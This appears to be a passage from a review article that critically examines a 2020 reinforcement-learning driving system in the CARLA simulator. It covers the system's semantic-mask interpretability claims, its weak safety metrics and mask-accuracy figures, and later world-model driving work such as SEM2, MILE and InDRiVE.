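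Chen and colleagues measured the average return over five trials of ten drives each and plotted it as training progressed. All three variants did significantly better than every baseline, and they write that most baselines "almost do not work at all". They do not rank the variants in their discussion or give the final returns as numbers.

The comparison with SAC is the most informative, because the sensors-only variant uses the same RL algorithm and encoder layers. It differs mainly in that it also learns to reconstruct its observations and predict the next latent state. The result is therefore much better evidence than the camera baseline of 2019. A likely explanation, from Lee and colleagues, is that a policy that cannot yet drive earns few useful rewards, whereas the latent model can learn from every image from the start.

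The baselines may account for part of the gap. Their LSTM had a size of 40 and an output of 100 numbers, compared with 288 in the latent state, and Chen and colleagues do not report trying other sizes. DrQ, a simpler method from 2020, helps SAC learn from images by training it on artificially varied copies of them, without a latent model. On the simulated bodies, Lee's method did only as well as DrQ or slightly better. Chen's paper does not include DrQ, so the latent model may have less of an advantage over a well-trained SAC than the learning curves suggest.

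The sensors-only variant also beat the baselines, so the mask labels were not essential for learning to drive. The variant that receives the mask is similar to the 2019 roundabout system, but uses the sequential latent model instead of the frozen VAE. Chen and colleagues call it an extension of that system, but they did not compare the two experimentally. Such a comparison could have tested their explanation of the rear-end collisions.

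They also say their baselines are better than existing RL methods for driving, because most of those used only a front camera, ignored the past and relied on older algorithms. This argument compares the methods' components rather than their performance. Toromanoff's camera-only RL driver, published two months before the preprint, could already stop for traffic lights and pedestrians. The baselines mostly failed to learn, so they seem unlikely to have been better.

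The average return is also a poor measure of safety. Leaving the discount aside, a car that earns 6.4 per step for 100 steps and then crashes collects 640 − 200 = 440 points. A car that drives straight ahead at 4.5 m/s for 100 steps without crashing also collects 440. Chen and colleagues mention that their trained car still sometimes hit other vehicles, but they do not report how often, or how many drives ended without an incident, although both of Chen's 2019 papers had given success rates.

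Toromanoff and colleagues were already measuring such things in CARLA. They had defined ten test routes in the simulator's largest urban district, each with ten intersections in a row. Their main measure was the number of intersections the car crossed, and they recorded its behaviour at traffic lights and towards pedestrians separately.

Chen and colleagues report no test in an unseen town either. They trained and tested the car on the same 6 kilometres of road, so the network could have learned the layout of particular junctions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that their modular driver hit a stationary object about once every 10 kilometres in the town its developers had used, but about once every 440 metres in a new one.

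All the baselines were RL algorithms, so the results do not show whether the new system drove better than a modular system or an imitation learner. Chen's March 2019 imitation learner would have been a suitable baseline for the third variant, since both take an overhead image as input.

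## What the semantic mask shows, and how the work was received, 2020 to 2026

"Interpretable" in the title of the 2020 paper refers to the semantic mask. Chen and colleagues argue that a black-box policy is poorly suited to a safety-critical task, and that people need to know whether and how the car understands its surroundings. They claim that the mask explains the learned policy by showing this understanding in a picture that people can read.

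Earlier attempts to explain driving networks had mostly produced heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a camera image that most influence the output. Jianyu Chen and colleagues call this information "rather weak" because it mostly shows which parts of the image the network attends to. A heatmap can highlight a van at the roadside without showing whether the network has detected a vehicle there, or at what distance. Li Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), who surveyed more than 250 papers in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, likewise write that heatmaps provide limited information, and add that their validity is difficult to evaluate.

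### What the mask contains and how accurate it is

The mask has four layers:

- the map, with drivable areas and lane markings;
- the planned route, as a thick blue line;
- other road users, as green boxes at their present and recent positions;
- the car itself, as a red box.

Two of these layers, the route and the car's own box, are little evidence of how well the system perceives its surroundings. The route is already in the lidar image that the system receives, so the network only has to reproduce it in the mask. The car's own box stays in the same place if the mask is centred on the car, as the 2019 picture was. The accuracy of the map and the other vehicles is therefore a better test of perception.

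Chen and colleagues show sample frames in which the mask reproduces the road layout well, although the sensor data doesn't directly indicate whether the car is at an intersection or a roundabout. They count it as an advantage that the system does this without a stored high-definition map. But the frames come from the training town, which the network may have memorised.

To measure accuracy, they compared the decoded masks with the correct ones over N = 10,000 simulated frames. The error is

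e = (1/N) Σ [sum of |m̂ − m| / (64 × 64 × 3)],

where m̂ is the decoded mask, m is the correct one, and each colour value lies between 0 and 1. The result was 0.032, which Chen and colleagues describe as high accuracy.

The reported average error of 0.032 is a poor measure of how well the decoder reproduces individual cars, because a decoder could miss one car in every frame and still achieve it. A rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows why. Suppose the mask covers a square 40 metres on a side, as the 2019 image did. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide then fills about 23 of the 4,096 pixels. If the decoder leaves that car out, and every colour value in those pixels is wrong by the maximum of 1, the error for the frame rises by 23/4,096, or about 0.006, which is less than a fifth of the reported average.

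A moving car takes up more of the mask because its past positions are drawn too. With one second of past positions at 8 m/s, the car would fill about 64 pixels, and missing it would add at most 0.016, still only half the reported average. Rare misses barely affect the average; leaving out the 23-pixel car in one frame out of a hundred would raise it by less than 0.0001.

The share of vehicles that appear in the mask, and the distance between their drawn and true positions, would have been far more informative. Chen and colleagues also give no score for a decoder that always draws the same typical street, so it is hard to tell how good 0.032 is.

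### Two collisions

Chen and colleagues also use the mask to examine two failures. In one, the car hits another vehicle at an intersection, and the decoded mask does not contain that vehicle. They suspect that the low resolution of the sensor images caused the omission, since the vehicle is hardly visible in the 64-by-64 camera image. In the other, a vehicle is partly in the car's lane, but the mask shows it entirely within its own lane. They attribute this to the training data, in which vehicles almost always kept to their lanes.

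This is the best evidence that the mask is useful. A crash report without it would record only two collisions with other vehicles, but the masks suggest sharper images as a remedy for the first failure and more varied training data for the second. A heatmap would probably not have revealed the second error, because the network did respond to the vehicle but got its position wrong.

Still, these are two selected cases. Chen and colleagues do not report how many collisions they examined, how often the mask was correct just before a crash, or how often it was wrong during drives without a crash. If the mask often misses vehicles that the car then avoids, a vehicle missing from the mask before a crash does little to explain the crash. The decoder can also make mistakes, so the latent state may still include a vehicle that the mask omits. Even a policy with perfect information might have crashed.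 Almost all the failures in 2019 were rear-end collisions, and the reward may have contributed to those.

### Whether the policy uses what the mask shows

"Interpretable" here can mean that the latent state contains the information, that the policy uses it, or that a person can tell why the policy chose one action over another. The mask experiments test only the first of these.

The decoder and the policy are separate networks that both read the latent state. The policy never receives the mask, so switching off the decoder after training would leave the driving unchanged. If the car brakes before a junction while the mask shows a vehicle crossing, the policy may be braking for that vehicle, or it may have learned to slow down at every junction. The mask would look the same in both cases. One could distinguish them by altering the latent state until the vehicle disappears from the mask and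 checking whether the policy still brakes, but Chen and colleagues did not run such a test.

The policy can also depend on things the mask leaves out. The model reconstructs the camera image as well as the mask from the latent state, so that state may encode the weather, the buildings or the colour of a traffic light, and the policy can respond to any of them.

Chen and colleagues are more careful in the paper's conclusion than in its title. They write that the method "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". They attribute this to the model-free policy and propose model-based methods to improve both driving and interpretability. A car that compared predicted outcomes before acting could at least display those predictions.

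Decoded pictures and this weakness both became common in end-to-end driving. Li Chen and colleagues found that many imitation-learning systems decode their internal features into segmented images, depth or detected objects. They write that most of these outputs have "no explicit impact on the final driving decision", and that some serve only as an additional safety check. The same description fits Jianyu Chen's system, although they were not discussing it. They cite his paper for reducing the data that RL needs and leave it out of their section on interpretability.

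They are more positive about cost learning, where the predicted picture helps to choose the path. Such a system generates many candidate paths, gives each a cost, for example for crossing an area that it predicts will be occupied, and takes the path with the lowest cost. A vehicle in the picture therefore affects the decision directly, and an engineer can look up why a rejected path had a high cost. This approach requires more work on labels and maps, which end-to-end learning was meant to avoid.

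### SEM2 and the semantic filter

The most direct reply to the 2020 paper was *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022), by Gao, Mu and colleagues, including Shengbo Eben Li, who had also co-written the 2020 paper. They object that the latent states of earlier systems, including Chen's, contain a lot of information irrelevant to driving, such as clouds, rain and buildings. A policy that uses all this information can change its behaviour when only the weather has changed.

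Their system, SEM2, builds on DreamerV2, an RL algorithm that trains its policy inside a world model, which is learned and predicts how the environment will respond to actions. SEM2 still builds a full latent state from camera and lidar, and decodes the sensor images from it. A small network called the semantic filter extracts features from the latent state, and the mask decoder, the reward predictor and the policy take only these features as input. The filter is trained on the errors in the predicted mask and reward, but not on the policy's errors.

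SEM2 also changes the training data. Ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments, so Gao and colleagues saved the last 64 steps before each collision or lane departure. As the car's success rate rose, they included more of these recordings in training, up to half of the data.

They trained the systems for 300,000 steps in a CARLA town with 100 other vehicles and used almost the same reward as Chen. They added two terms, one of which penalises the car for coming within 8 metres of the vehicle in front without braking hard. The table shows the percentage of test drives with each outcome. A drive succeeded if the car lasted 500 steps and collected more than 300 points. This required little progress, since a car averaging slightly above 0.7 m/s would collect enough points if it incurred no other penalties.

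| System | Success | Collision | Left the lane | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.0 | 8.0 | 33.0 | 41.0 |
| DreamerV2 with a mask decoder | 51.0 | 29.0 | 19.3 | 0.7 |
| SEM2 without the extra dangerous data | 64.7 | 26.3 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| SEM2 | 79.7 | 14.3 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The filter cut lane departures by more than half but barely changed the number of collisions, while the extra data nearly halved collisions. SAC's low collision rate means little because it could only drive in a straight line and covered 56 metres on average. Its poor driving is consistent with Chen's finding that SAC learns poorly from sensor images without a latent model.

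Gao and colleagues then changed the weather and added random black and white dots to the camera image. DreamerV2's average return fell by 13% in heavy rain and 16% at a wet sunset, while SEM2's rose by 1% and 2%. The filtered features also changed much less than DreamerV2's latent state. DreamerV2's drops were smaller than the standard deviation of its returns, but the results fit the claim that the filter removes information about the weather.

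SEM2 comes closer to showing that the policy uses what the mask contains. Its policy can read only features that training has shaped to produce the mask and predict the reward, whereas the policy in Chen's system could read the whole latent state, including everything needed to rebuild the camera image. SEM2's policy may still ignore a vehicle that these features contain, and the filter may keep details that the mask does not show. Gao and colleagues did not test whether removing a vehicle from the features changed the car's behavior. They compared SEM2 with DreamerV2, not with Chen's system, so they did not measure how much irrelevant detail affected his policy.

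In a further experiment, adding a mask decoder to DreamerV2, without the filter, made no significant difference to its driving. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decoder mainly contributes to interpretability. This suggests that learning to draw the mask does little to help a policy that reads the full latent state. Chen's own results are consistent with this, since the variant trained without masks also beat all the baselines.

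Shengbo Eben Li also co-authored *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system with a similar design. It combines the views of six cameras into overhead features, which feed an RL policy. Lu and colleagues trained the system in one CARLA town and tested it in seven, counting a drive as a failure if the car hit anything within 128 steps. In light traffic the average collision rate was 12%, compared with 34% for an earlier camera-based RL system. A decoder also turns the features into an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles. Lu and colleagues say that this makes the policy's decisions more transparent, but their evidence is a handful of sample frames. They give no accuracy figure and do not test whether the policy relies on what the picture shows, so they offer less evidence of interpretability than Chen did four years earlier.

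### World models for driving after 2020

Chen's latent dynamics already formed a world model, although his policy did not plan with it. Li Chen and colleagues see such models as a promising way to reduce the simulated driving that RL needs, but warn against building them around raw camera images, where small details such as traffic lights easily get lost. They suggest overhead images instead.

One of their examples is MILE, from the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Cambridge. Hu, Corrado and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* and trained it on 32 hours of driving by the RL driver Roach. MILE learns by imitation and needs no reward. Its camera images are 600 by 960, with about 140 times as many pixels as Chen's, and its overhead picture includes pedestrians and the colour of traffic lights. As in Chen's system, one latent state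 feeds both the policy and the decoder that draws the picture. In a new town with new weather, MILE's driving score was 61, compared with 47 for the best earlier system tested and 88 for Roach, the driver it imitated.

MILE provides some of the evidence that Chen's paper lacks. Hu and colleagues tested whether the policy used the memory in the latent state or relied only on the newest image. When they added random noise to the past latent state during driving, the reward fell from about 7,500 to 3,600. They also cut off the camera for part of the time, so that the model had to predict each new latent state without images. The car drove as well as before with up to 30% of the drive in this mode. The policy therefore depends on the memory in the latent state. However, these tests disturb or replace the whole state, so they cannot show whether the policy reacts to one particular vehicle in the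 picture.

Training MILE without the overhead picture lowered its score from 61 to 55. This seems to contradict Gao's result, but the evidence is weak because each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 3, and two other reduced versions of MILE scored slightly higher than the full one. If the effect is real, a likely reason is that MILE's picture includes traffic lights, which its expert obeyed and which are easy to miss in a camera image.

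MILE can also predict several futures from the same moment. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the car drives through a green light in one future and stops in the other because the light turns red. These pictures come closer than Chen's mask to giving a reason for an action, because they connect each action to an expected event. But in both MILE and SEM2, a network selects the action from the current state without comparing futures, so the pictures of what the car might do do not show how the network selected the action.

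In 2024, the RL system Think2Drive became the first learned driver to complete routes on CARLA's second leaderboard, which adds 39 types of difficult traffic situation. It trained with a world model, but the simulator gave it exact vehicle positions, detailed maps and the state of the traffic lights. *End-to-end Driving in High-Interaction Traffic Scenarios with Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Ramble, a system that uses four cameras and lidar instead. Li and colleagues considered raw sensor data too complex to reconstruct, so they prepared the encoder for RL by training it to produce an overhead picture, and only then trained the world model and the policy. They claim the best results on the leaderboard, but the rows for Ramble in their results tables are empty, so the claim is unsupported.

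Yang, Jia and colleagues followed with Raw2Drive at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, which also combines RL with world models for end-to-end driving on the newer CARLA tasks. Later papers that cite Raw2Drive include *CausalDrive* (2026). The subject has since grown enough to have its own taxonomy, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026). *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends world models to several driving styles.

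*InDRiVE* (2025) tests its policy in an unfamiliar town, which Chen's paper did not do. The agent first trains its world model without any driving reward, by exploring situations where the model's predictions disagree. The table gives success rates in per cent for this method and for ICM, which uses a different form of curiosity to explore. Neither policy was trained further in the new town.

| Route | InDRiVE, familiar town | InDRiVE, new town | ICM, familiar town | ICM, new town |
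|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 76.5 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| Right turn | 85.5 | 82.1 | 61.2 | 44.9 |
| Left turn | 75.4 | 70.9 | 63.0 | 55.1 |
| Two turns | 65.2 | 64.8 | 57.4 | 49.2 |

InDRiVE lost less than 5 percentage points on every route, while ICM lost between 8 and 24. A latent world model can therefore transfer to new streets, but how well it transfers depends on its training data.

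### Uptake and Chen's plans

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 259 citations of the 2020 paper in mid-2026. Not all concern interpretability. Gao's team also used the paper's reward, and Li Chen's survey discusses the paper as an example of a world model. Jianyu Chen released his driving environment as gym-carla, an open-source package that connects CARLA to the standard Gym interface for RL programs, so other researchers can train their own algorithms without writing that connection.

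Chen and colleagues planned to use offline RL for real cars, which learns a policy from recorded driving without trial and error on the road. In the paper's biography, Chen describes a broader aim of building systems that efficiently learn safe and reliable control for industrial robots as well as cars.
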